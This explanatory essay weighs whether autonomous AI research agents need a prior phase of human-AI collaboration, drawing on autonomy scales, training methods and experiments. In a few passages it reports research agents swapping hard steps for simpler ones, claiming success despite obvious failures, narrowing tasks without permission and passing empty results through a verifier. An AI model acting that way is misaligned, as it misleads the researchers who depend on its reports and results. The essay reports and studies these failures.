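# Whether autonomous AI researchers must be preceded by a phase of human-AI collaboration

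## What the question is

AI systems now do a growing part of scientific research, especially in computing and mathematics. They search the literature, write code, run experiments, prove theorems and draft papers, while people mostly still choose the questions and judge the answers. Some researchers expect AI to do research without people only after a period of collaboration, because working together supplies training data, tested methods and trust. Others expect newer training methods to shorten this period or make it unnecessary.

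If AI systems must collaborate with humans before they can do research alone, people get time to check the systems' judgement before handing them alignment research, the work of making AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions. People also get more warning time, the period between the first public signs that AI can do a kind of research and when it does that research without humans.

### One project, three ways

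Suppose a team on a small machine-learning project has a few dozen labelled examples and several candidate models, and has to pick the model that will do best on new data. Teams usually use cross-validation, in which they set part of the data aside, train on the rest, test on the part set aside, then repeat with a different part. There are many variants, such as leave-one-out, which sets aside a single example each time and so takes as many training runs as there are examples. The research question is which variant gives the most trustworthy estimate of a model's performance on new data when data are scarce.

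A researcher with an AI assistant would choose the variants, ask the assistant for code or a summary of earlier work, run the comparison and write it up. The researcher would also have to notice any odd results. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, calls this arrangement human-led and AI-assisted, meaning that the AI speeds up particular tasks while the researcher organises the inquiry and makes every important judgement.

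In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system do the project twice, once alone and once with human corrections. The system has 23 stages, from choosing an angle to checking citations, and language-model agents carry out nearly all of them. Running alone, it planned eight variants of cross-validation, wrote the code and finished a manuscript. Every variant's measured bias and variance were exactly zero. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The manuscript scored 4.0 on a ten-point scale, where 5 counts as acceptance.

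In the corrected run, the system received human guidance to make sure that the variants gave different results, that leave-one-out fitted the time budget, and that the manuscript claimed nothing absent from the logs. The system then compared nine procedures and found real differences between them. The paper was still only exploratory, but it stated its limits and scored 8.0. Over ten projects of this size, finished papers averaged 4.0 with no guidance and 7.3 with guidance at a few chosen points. They averaged only 5.2 with approval at all 23 stages, so the gain came from a few well-placed instructions. However, Liu, Qiu and colleagues scripted those instructions in advance, and no live researcher took part.

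A *collaboration phase* is a period in which human and AI together do a job better than either does alone. The cross-validation runs test only half of that definition, because the pair beat the AI alone but nobody timed or graded a human doing the project without the AI. The human contributes *human steering*, which means choosing the problem, correcting the course or judging the result while an AI does the work. The phase ends when steering stops improving the outcome. *PaperClaw* (2026), which describes another paper-writing system, has a small example of what that would look like. A steered run and an unsteered run both scored 7.0, while another unsteered run that stalled before it had measured anything scored 3.0. This suggests that steering rescues weak runs but does little for strong ones, though the tie is thin evidence because the two runs were on different topics.

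An *autonomous research agent* is an AI system that chooses steps, runs experiments and draws conclusions over a whole project without human correction along the way. The system that produced eight rows of zeros meets this definition, which doesn't require useful results. The dispute is over what it takes to get an agent that does useful research unattended.

### A scale of autonomy

Several groups have tried to place research systems on a scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives one with six levels. King helped build Adam, a laboratory robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s.

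| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Carries out only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, the hypotheses, the experiments and the conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Does one bounded task, such as analysing data or retrieving literature | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
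| 2: Workflow autonomy | Joins several tasks together and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly to select, approve and pass on information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a question and a range of experiments fixed beforehand | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
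| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions and hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, combines the results and reports them, within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes | Stay out of the discovery process |

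On this scale, the researcher with an assistant is at about Level 1 and the corrected run at about Level 2. The run with no corrections is near Level 3, because people chose its topic. King's levels measure only how much people intervene. King notes that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and that a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work. People may also closely supervise a very capable system for safety or legal reasons.

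Other scales draw the lines differently. *AutoResearch AI* has five levels, L0 to L4, and sorts systems largely by who verifies the output. It reserves L3 for systems whose results are scientifically credible without routine human checking, so the unattended cross-validation run would be at L2, one level lower than on King's scale. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the top level is Level 4, "AI as Research Associate", where the researcher still reviews intermediate results, steers, verifies correctness and decides what merits publication. A claim that a system has reached "Level 4" therefore means little unless the scale is specified. A single project can also be at different levels for different kinds of work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives experimentation and monitoring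 a separate five-level scale, ranging from an AI that helps interpret individual results to one that picks the research questions.

A scale of autonomy levels doesn't show that anyone has to pass through each level to reach the next. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) encourages the opposite reading by presenting four levels as a journey from computational tool to creative collaborator. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), which summarises the best-known scale of this type, states that its six levels of vehicle automation "imply no particular order of market introduction". Google's car project later decided against selling a car at a middle level of that scale and aimed for full self-driving, but its engineers had tried a middle level first. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), full self-driving had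 not always been the plan, and in 2012 the project had employees share the driving with its software on freeway commutes.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

"Collaboration has to come first" can be a claim about data, about the order in which abilities appear, or about institutions.

As a claim about data, the view that collaboration must come first means that nobody can train a good autonomous research agent without *collaboration records*, which are logs of humans and AI working together, including prompts, corrections, rejected attempts and final choices. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes a proof that people and an AI system worked out together, and proposes using signals from those interactions to improve the system, with the long-term aim of automating theorem proving. This plan is some evidence that collaboration records are useful,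 but no evidence that training fails without them.

The claim that collaboration must come first could mean only that a system able to do part of the research must exist before one able to do all of it. OpenAI's goals follow this order, with an automated "research intern" first and an automated researcher later. This reading makes the claim much weaker, because it leaves open whether anyone works with the partial system, and for how long.

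The institutional claim is that people hand work over to an AI system only after working alongside it for a period, no matter how capable it already is.

In Utah, the institutional claim holds by itself for medical prescribing. The state lets a company called Legion use AI to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after the fact, with a required agreement rate of 99%, and after that they check random samples every month. A second company, Nolla Health, has a similar arrangement for first prescriptions of acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the company's account that clinicians already agreed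 with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The pilot still begins with a physician approving every prescription for 100 patients.

The AI does the same job throughout these pilots, and the only change is how closely a doctor checks it. The period of joint work is compulsory because the state made it a condition, and the reviews exist to prove that the system is safe. The pilots therefore don't show that AI must gain its abilities in a certain order, since nobody is waiting for a more able system. They don't show a need for training data either, since they would have the same stages if nobody ever trained a model on the reviews.

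The order claim can also hold without the other two. Suppose a laboratory trains a model in March that can code an experiment but can't design one, then a model in June that can do both, and no researcher ever uses the March model. A partial system came first, but nobody gathered collaboration records or waited for trust to build up.

The data claim is different because it implies the order claim, though the order claim doesn't imply it. Collaboration records can't exist until an AI system can do some of the work, so if the records are indispensable, a partial system must come first.

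The cross-validation experiment therefore shows only that human corrections helped one system in 2026. The corrected paper's higher score can't show whether a later system will need the record of those corrections to work without human help.

### Training methods and kinds of data

The data claim depends on how developers train these systems. In *imitation learning*, they train a model to reproduce recorded behaviour, usually that of humans. Given enough finished analyses, the model learns to produce the next line an analyst would have written. If the records leave something out, the model has to learn it another way.

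In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards what scored well, so nobody has to supply an example of a good answer. The score often comes from a *verifier*, which is any automatic scorer, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a benchmark. *Synthetic data* are training examples generated by a model or program rather than collected from people. These methods are easy to combine. For example, a model can attempt a thousand problems, a verifier can discard the failures, and the remaining solutions can become training examples for the next model.

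The system in *AutoResearchClaw* has a verifier that compares every number in a draft with a registry of logged measurements and rejects the paper if a number in its results has no match. This catches fabricated numbers, but the eight rows of zeros passed because the code had logged them. If a developer used that check as the only score in RL, the empty paper would count as a success, and training would push the model towards writing more papers like it.

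Much of research has no good automatic check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that most tests of AI research ability measure how well an agent improves a fixed metric, which leaves out choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising a dead end. They instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since overtaken the ones in the study. But the difference between a task with a verifier and a task that needs an expert's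 judgement doesn't depend on the model.

Where no verifier exists, developers have more reason to want human examples, and the kind of example matters. *Records of human work* are what people produce without AI, such as papers, code, game records and measured protein structures. These records are plentiful, but a published paper leaves out most of how the work was done. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked 23 machine-learning papers against a list of 8,921 things that someone would need to know to reproduce them. The papers fully specified 45.4% of these, and only 37.3% of those needed for writing the code. Papers also mostly leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas.

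Some of what is missing is know-how that experts rarely write down. *MatClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent for materials research, found that the agent was reliable at coding and submitting computing jobs, which textbooks and code repositories document well. It was weak at the practical judgements that specialists make by habit. One-sentence instructions from a researcher made up for much of this weakness, and a log of the session would record those instructions, which are not in textbooks.

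Liu, Pei and colleagues argue that a researcher who works through an AI agent leaves a written trail of dead ends and changes of mind, and that each acceptance, rejection or revision is a signal about what good research looks like. They also analysed 24,008 runs by AI agents on research-engineering problems and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost, so agents can evidently produce many dead ends without a human. If collaboration records contain something that synthetic data can't replace, it is more likely to be the human's judgement of the attempts than the dead ends themselves.

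Researchers disagree about how much of that judgement today's logs capture. Liu, Pei and colleagues say that the full course of a project already exists as text in the conversation between researcher and agent. *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) argues instead that current logs omit the state of the work that prompted a request and what the person did with the answer. It proposes a format that would also store the person's feedback, the context of the problem and the details of the model. The objection seems right for anything the researcher doesn't type. If someone rejects a suggestion and fixes the code by hand, the conversation log doesn't contain that correction.

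## The case that collaboration must come first

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) make the clearest argument that collaboration must come first. They tried four times to automate machine-learning papers and mostly failed. From these attempts, they conclude that large language models (LLMs) have never seen records of how research gets done, and that experts working with AI could supply those records.

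### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

Trehan and Chopra tested how far language models could take an idea towards a finished paper with few special tools and little human help. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, experiment plans, evaluation, revisions and paper outline. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Each idea combined two published papers. For the first three ideas, Trehan and Chopra asked researchers who had written those papers for comments before going ahead.

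The first attempt was about agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The coding agent kept going back to an unmaintained version of the game software, and twice it delivered a simplified prototype instead of the planned program.

The second was a planning method for environments where actions have random outcomes. Training finished less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the search procedure, which was the whole point of the idea, with a standard method. The test was also too easy to distinguish the new method from the one it was compared with, since both avoided nearly every failure.

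The third attempt changed how an AI system learns to predict its surroundings, scoring its predictions on meaning instead of individual pixels. The agent rebuilt an existing system for comparison but mistakenly fed it rewards of zero. The rebuilt system performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison worthless.

The fourth attempt produced a paper testing a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The idea was that a jailbreak would make a model's answers inconsistent, so a detector could ask for several answers and measure how much they differed in meaning. The detector missed 85–98% of jailbreaks. One of the six agents then redirected the project towards explaining the failure, which happened mostly because well-trained models refused in nearly the same words every time. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that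 required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper. Trehan and Chopra had chosen the idea because it looked easy to carry out, but they still had to point out faulty outputs and tone down the draft's claims.

They sorted the problems into six failure modes:

- **Bias towards training data:** agents used outdated libraries and familiar data formats even when their instructions said otherwise.
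- **Implementation drift:** when a step was slow or difficult, agents replaced it with something simpler.
- **Loss of memory and context:** over long sessions, agents forgot earlier settings and decisions.
- **Overexcitement:** agents reported success despite obvious failures and exaggerated the importance of their results.
- **Weak domain knowledge:** agents picked unsuitable methods to compare against, and carried on when the comparison was plainly broken.
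- **Weak scientific taste:** agents designed experiments that couldn't answer the question, including one with a single random seed.

Only the last two are clearly about knowledge that papers leave out. Forgetting is a limit on how much a model can keep track of. Trehan and Chopra think overexcitement probably comes from training that rewards models for pleasing people. If so, more human feedback of the same kind could make it worse.

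### The argument from missing records

Trehan and Chopra list several things that the scientific literature omits. A paper's reference list shows what its authors decided to cite, but a research agent also needs to learn which papers to ignore, and nobody publishes that. Failed attempts and the reasons for dropping an approach are mostly missing too. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observe that mathematicians don't systematically record why an obvious strategy fails, and that models are correspondingly overconfident in existing methods.

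For example, one of the researchers whose paper inspired the third attempt replied that the idea was among the first things they had tried, and that scoring predictions on meaning can lose the fine detail needed to control a robot or a game character. An agent that learns from published papers could easily miss that experience, which came out here in a single email.

Trehan and Chopra infer that experts should first use language models on platforms that log the work, and that developers can then train agents on the logs to do the same tasks alone. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

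1. Much research skill is tacit, meaning that researchers use it without being able to write it all down.
2. Papers record what worked and leave out most of the failures, detours and reasons.
3. The missing process becomes visible only when experts are at work.
4. Work with an AI assistant is the cheapest place to record that process.
5. Therefore a phase of collaboration has to come before useful autonomous research agents.

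The argument depends most on the third premise, because if the missing knowledge can be found elsewhere, collaboration is just one way to get it. The fourth premise is about cost, so it can't show that a good source of data is a necessary one.

The first two premises have the best support. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defends them for the natural sciences, using the search for solid battery electrolytes as an example. Several laboratories may have tested a family of materials and abandoned it without publishing anything. Experienced researchers may also know that a published conductivity figure reflects the shape of the sample rather than the material, but the papers a model is trained on don't include that warning.

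Some evidence also suggests that failures are valuable training data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on one laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. In another study they cite, chemists gave a training set the same bias towards successes as the published literature, and the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Both experiments tested predictions of chemical reactions, a much narrower skill than running a research project.

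For the fourth premise, Liu, Pei and colleagues point out that journals of negative results never caught on because writing up failures was extra work with no reward. Working through an AI agent already leaves a written trail, so they estimate that recording the process takes almost no extra work.

### Learning inside real projects

*The Agentification of Scientific Research* (Qi, 2026) reaches a similar position from physics. In Qi's account, AI first gets access to researchers' tools, then takes over routine work such as data cleaning and instrument debugging, and eventually contributes as much as a graduate student. Qi compares the early stages to training a beginning student, who also learns how projects run by doing constrained tasks. Along the way, the AI would encounter failed trials, odd instrument behaviour and decisions made on the spot, none of which are in ordinary training data.

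Qi comes closer than anyone else here to saying that collaboration is required: "Experts must lead AI in research to expose it to real data". But much of the data Qi describes comes from the laboratory, and an agent running an instrument alone overnight would see failed trials too. The expert is needed mainly for the decisions. Qi also thinks the most important next step is for AI to learn continuously during a task, as people do from a few examples or a short discussion. An AI that could do that might need only a brief apprenticeship in each new field, rather than a large archive of past sessions.

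In *Mathematicians* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Freedman proposes collecting such records deliberately, in a workspace shared by the leading AI systems where "human collaborators agree to have all their inputs and queries used as training data". Mathematicians would post workable ideas without writing full papers, the AI systems would pass the ideas to others who could use them, and a score of how useful each idea had been could count towards jobs and grants. Freedman also advises mathematicians to push the AI on a hard problem until it gets stuck. These sessions would be especially informative because they would show what a person tries when the model is stuck.

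However, Freedman never says that AI needs the workspace to do mathematics alone. The proposal came weeks after OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated proofs, and it is partly about what mathematicians should do now. It is meant to strengthen AI systems and keep a role for people, and it would make sense even if the systems were going to improve without it.

Trehan and Chopra are similarly cautious. They say that before fully autonomous scientists exist, we will "likely" see smaller modules that build up data for the next round of training. They present expert sessions as a way to collect the missing data, and they plan to collect some themselves, but they don't argue that every other source would fail.

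### The argument from trust

Another argument for collaboration would hold even if training data were plentiful. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) surveys AI tools for every stage of research and finds that they produce results faster than anyone can verify them. Generated code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm, and a fluent manuscript may contain claims that the experiments don't support. Mistakes also carry over from one stage to the next. The paper recommends that people check the work at each handover and remain responsible for judgement and interpretation.

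On this view, people learn how much to trust an AI system by working with it and finding out which results they can accept and which they need to check. Some systems try to help with this, such as the paper-writing system from Liu, Qiu and colleagues, which can pause and ask the researcher for a decision when its estimated uncertainty passes a learned threshold. Before relying on the threshold, people need to compare those estimates with the system's mistakes. They could do this during joint projects, but they could also test the system on problems with known answers.

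Kong and colleagues call human-governed collaboration the "most credible deployment paradigm", which is a judgement about how to use AI now. They support it partly with a randomised study at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, where AI feedback improved human peer reviews in 89% of cases. This shows that AI can help reviewers, but not that collaboration works better than full automation. They also worry that a junior researcher who lets AI plan the experiments may never learn what makes evidence decisive. A long collaboration phase could therefore weaken the judgement that makes human oversight useful.

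Using collaboration to measure trustworthiness has a further problem. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a framework in which an AI agent gets more autonomy when people rarely correct it. The paper includes complacency among the risks, since people may make few corrections either because the agent is good or because they have stopped paying attention. Joint work is therefore good evidence of trustworthiness only if someone keeps checking carefully throughout.

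### Newer models fail differently

Trehan and Chopra used mid-2025 models in their experiments, and those models are now far behind the best. They tried four ideas and didn't test which parts of their system mattered, so their study can't show how common each failure was even then. To support their forecast, they cited a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for the best models of November 2025. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50%.

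Some of the six failures have since faded. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the experiments described earlier, which mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. Most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of software errors, but the agents did not. Overexcitement was gone too, as the agents dropped their bold initial claims when the evidence was negative.

But both agents gave up their most ambitious targets too quickly. They had six days, yet they dropped these targets within the first ten hours, after small and underpowered tests, and never fundamentally changed direction again. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports similar problems on a benchmark where agents pursue follow-up ideas suggested by the researchers who wrote 15 papers from US national laboratories. The agents checked their work too leniently, backtracked too little and narrowed the task without permission.

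This pattern fits the argument from missing records quite well. Agents got better at engineering, which is well documented, but they still did badly at a poorly documented skill, knowing when to abandon an approach or give it a fairer test.

Missing information may not be the whole explanation, though. Kirgis and colleagues had AI reviewers criticise the drafts, and they raised many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on, which looks more like poor use of advice than a lack of it. If AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could use their scores in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

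### Other ways to fill the gap

A missing record does not show that only collaboration can supply it. Failed attempts are the easiest part to get elsewhere, because AI agents produce so many. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) presents 800 research runs by AI agents on 100 tasks, with the failures in each run labelled and sorted into 45 patterns. An AI judge labelled the failures by reading the logs, code and reports. It was first calibrated against human judgements, so people were still needed as graders, though not as research partners.

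Records like these can help. Liu, Pei and colleagues gave two agents the same five machine-learning engineering tasks. Both agents had a description of an existing solution and its code, and one also had a structured record of what earlier AI agents had tried, including the dead ends. The agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one, it found a productive approach after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes. But the agent with the record finished with the better score on only three tasks. On another task, it kept to a design recommended in the record, and the other agent overtook it with an idea the record didn't include. A record of failures can save time and still discourage originality, and the same might be true of records from human experts.

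Agents can also recover some tacit knowledge from work that people have already published. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code to reproduce a paper's results, filling in details the paper omits. First, it studies the code of related papers to see what the authors probably reused. Then it runs its own version and corrects it using the errors and results. Finally, it looks for practices shared across groups of similar papers, such as standard ways of preparing data. Across 40 recent papers, its results were on average within about 10% of those from the official code, without any expert sessions.

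This is good evidence against the third premise as it applies to implementation details. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as whatever is unspecified in the paper but can be determined from these extra sources. Their definition excludes anything that was never written into code, such as why a laboratory abandoned a project.

Collaboration records may not capture that kind of judgement either. *The Digital Apprentice* warns that any finite set of observations of an expert is consistent with many accounts of how the expert thinks. Suppose a researcher rejects an experiment as too small. The log can't show whether the researcher objects to small experiments in general, distrusts this measurement, or has seen the same idea fail before. More sessions would narrow the possibilities, but asking the researcher would be faster.

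Bisht and colleagues accept the strongest form of the first two premises but don't conclude that collaboration is the only way forward. They think AI is useful as a "co-scientist" today, but their proposals for reaching autonomy mostly involve other sources of data. They want AI developers to train on scientific simulators, AI systems to register every hypothesis before testing it so that failures are recorded, and journals to accept negative results. For laboratory skills, they suggest videos of experiments with commentary from experienced researchers. They also exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds.

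Bisht and colleagues recommend training AI on public reviews of papers and research proposals so that it learns to judge which questions are worth asking. Reviews of proposals are especially useful because the reviewer has to assess an idea before anyone knows the result. They record an expert's judgement, and often the reasons for it, and experts can write them without an AI partner.

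## The case that the collaboration phase can be skipped

Developers may be able to train autonomous research agents without a collaboration phase if reviews written without an AI partner can supply expert judgement. Three arguments support this view. The first is that learning from human demonstrations keeps a model near human level, a limit that trial and error avoids. The second is that records of human work, combined with a verifier, already provide enough to learn from. The third is that collaboration records would mostly train a model to assist, which is a different skill from running a project.

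### Demonstrations as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but probably not to surpass them. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They point out that a new theorem or technology isn't in the existing human data, so a model can't copy it. They think developers have nearly used up the human data that could still improve a strong model. They propose that agents learn instead from experience, meaning data they generate by acting and seeing what happens. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

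Some reinforcement learning has the same limit. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton call such scoring "human prejudgement". They prefer grounded rewards, such as the simulated strength of a new material, which come from the environment.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues more broadly from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning, which improve with more computing power. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton concludes that developers should build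 agents that "can discover like we can" rather than build in what people have already discovered.

A ceiling near human level would not rule out autonomous research, though, because an agent that ran projects as well as a competent scientist could already work without human steering. The argument therefore shows that demonstrations alone are unlikely to produce superhuman researchers, but not that developers can build a human-level researcher without them. Sutton grants that built-in human knowledge always helps in the short term, which would fit a collaboration phase that is useful for a few years and then becomes a hindrance.

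### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known program to learn without human demonstrations. It learned Go by playing itself and reached superhuman strength in three days. In October 2017 it prompted an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", their word for a sudden jump in which one AI system overtakes everyone else.

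Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence for fast progress. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each field and specialised components from many companies, which would stop any one system from getting far ahead of the rest. Go had centuries of such knowledge, including standard openings, tactics and a tradition of experts teaching children, but DeepMind discarded all of it and got a stronger program.

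Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI. But people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn to play Go well. Yudkowsky argued that to defend the old position, Hanson might now have to assume that the wider world is full of facts that even a very fast learner would struggle to pick up.

Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or predicting from data with linear regression. AlphaGo Zero was another, but the earlier ones had come nowhere near general intelligence. Most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. One capable system with a simple design is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would need to do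 most jobs in the economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would be more persuasive. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions from the debate, concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better".

AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass people at a task without first learning from them. But Go has a perfect verifier, and practice games take very little time or compute. Research rarely has either advantage. The evidence from language models is mixed. One fairly simple design now handles an enormous range of tasks, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but its training starts from a vast store of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson thought important.

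### Papers plus a verifier

The second argument is that an agent able to check its attempts can learn from its own failures, so it doesn't need the failures that papers leave out. All it needs from people is a problem worth solving and a way to tell whether a solution is good, and published papers contain both.

*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) turned papers into practice problems of this kind. One AI agent reads a paper and writes a task, a weak starting solution and a scoring program. A second agent independently implements the paper's method to set the score to beat, and a third reviews the instructions and the scoring. In one task, the solver has to estimate the state of a simulated weather system from noisy measurements of half its components. The starting solution has an average error of 1.786, and the paper's method has 1.390. The solver never sees the paper, so it must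 find its own way to reduce the error. Four models tried 120 of these tasks and beat the paper's method on 68.

The experiment shows that papers can supply tasks and scores, but not that training on those tasks produces a good researcher, because the models' weights stayed fixed. Wang, Yi and colleagues also chose papers that were easy to score. Of the 10,800 they screened, only 2,117 met their requirements, which included a numerical objective, a measured baseline and a method that fitted the computing budget. Human experts reviewed 90 of the finished tasks and were less confident than AI judges that the scoring would prevent shortcuts.

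### Learning to assist

In records of collaboration, the human and the AI do different jobs. In a log of the cross-validation project, the assistant would write code on request, and the researcher would notice that every result was zero. A model trained to reproduce the assistant's half would learn to write the code but would get little training in checking the results, because the researcher does that in the log. An autonomous agent has to do both jobs, possibly for days.

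Silver and Sutton come close to making this argument. They say that developers designed much of the reinforcement learning used for language models for short exchanges with a user, where the only goal is a good immediate answer and little carries over to the next conversation. They consider these methods unsuitable for long periods of independent work, where a step that doesn't help at first, or even does harm, may still contribute to later success.

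*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that directing a project is a separate skill. The paper describes a small model, Faraday, trained with reinforcement learning to reproduce results from papers while a much larger coding agent did the programming. In one project, the goal was to train a neural network to produce precisely timed signals. When the training failed, the coding agent started setting up the network by hand, which would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. Before the reinforcement learning, the small model had access to the same coding agent but scored worst of all the systems tested. It learned to direct the work better without any logs of humans directing an AI.

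However, the argument is much weaker against training on the human's half of the log. A developer could train a model to predict what the researcher does next, such as rejecting a suggestion, stopping a run or proposing a different test. These are the judgements that Liu, Pei and colleagues hope to collect. A model trained on them would be learning to direct research, although the record would be incomplete. A researcher with an assistant spends much of the time reacting to its output and may never write down a plan for the whole project.

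### What the position has to assume

To skip the collaboration phase, developers need rewards that a computer can calculate, trials that are practical to repeat many times, and a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

A reward that is easy to calculate can still fail to encourage discovery. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, rewarded a model for proposing AI research ideas that worked when an automated system tested them. The average idea improved, but the best idea, which usually matters more to a scientist, did not, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

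The same line of work shows how much computing trials can require. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), testing one batch of ideas took 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for one research problem and 1,024 for another. The larger batch tested ways to train a very small language model, and Si and colleagues limited each training run to 25 minutes. Even so, the batch used more than 400 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning needs many batches. If each experiment took a week, a batch would need about 400 times as much GPU time. Outside computing, money may not be enough to speed up experiments. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs real-world trials, and they say such delays could naturally slow AI self-improvement.

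The need for occasional success comes from the way reinforcement learning uses scores. In a common method, the model makes a batch of attempts at the same problem, and training favours those that scored above the batch's average. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, give the formula:

adjusted score = (score − batch average) / standard deviation of the batch

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If all 64 attempts in a batch fail, every score equals the average, so there is no better attempt for training to reinforce. If one attempt succeeds, the average is 1/64, the success gets an adjusted score of about +7.9, and each failure gets about −0.13. Training then pushes the model strongly towards what the successful attempt did.

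A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁴) of at least one success in a batch of 64 independent attempts. It learns nothing from the other 94% of batches. Falck and colleagues used batches of eight, which are even less likely to include a success.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a batch of 8 contains a success | Chance that a batch of 64 contains a success |
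|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 34% | 96% |

A method can therefore look hopeless with one model and work well with a somewhat better one. When the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the share of batches of 64 that are useful rises from almost none to almost all.

Developers can also make success less rare by giving partial credit. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can replicate findings in the social and behavioural sciences, divides 39 studies into 3,128 checkpoints, or about 80 per study. If a developer used checkpoints like these in training, an agent that found the right data but chose the wrong analysis would score higher than one that found nothing.

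Another option is to start with imitation. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) first trained a model on ideas from existing papers so that reinforcement learning wouldn't have to begin with a weak model. Collaboration records could help at this stage by taking a model from almost never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. But Kale and colleagues used records of human work instead, and a better general-purpose model might not need the extra examples.

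### Grading research without a general verifier

The best objection to skipping the collaboration phase is that nobody has a general verifier of research quality. Falck and colleagues write that a reward for the broad goal of scientific research is "hard, if not impossible, to define". *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about research plans, which have no correct answer to check against. Experts can judge a plan, but not at the scale training requires.

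Supporters of skipping the phase can reply that a grader only has to be right often enough to push training in a useful direction. Developers may be able to build such a grader from papers, replications or citations.

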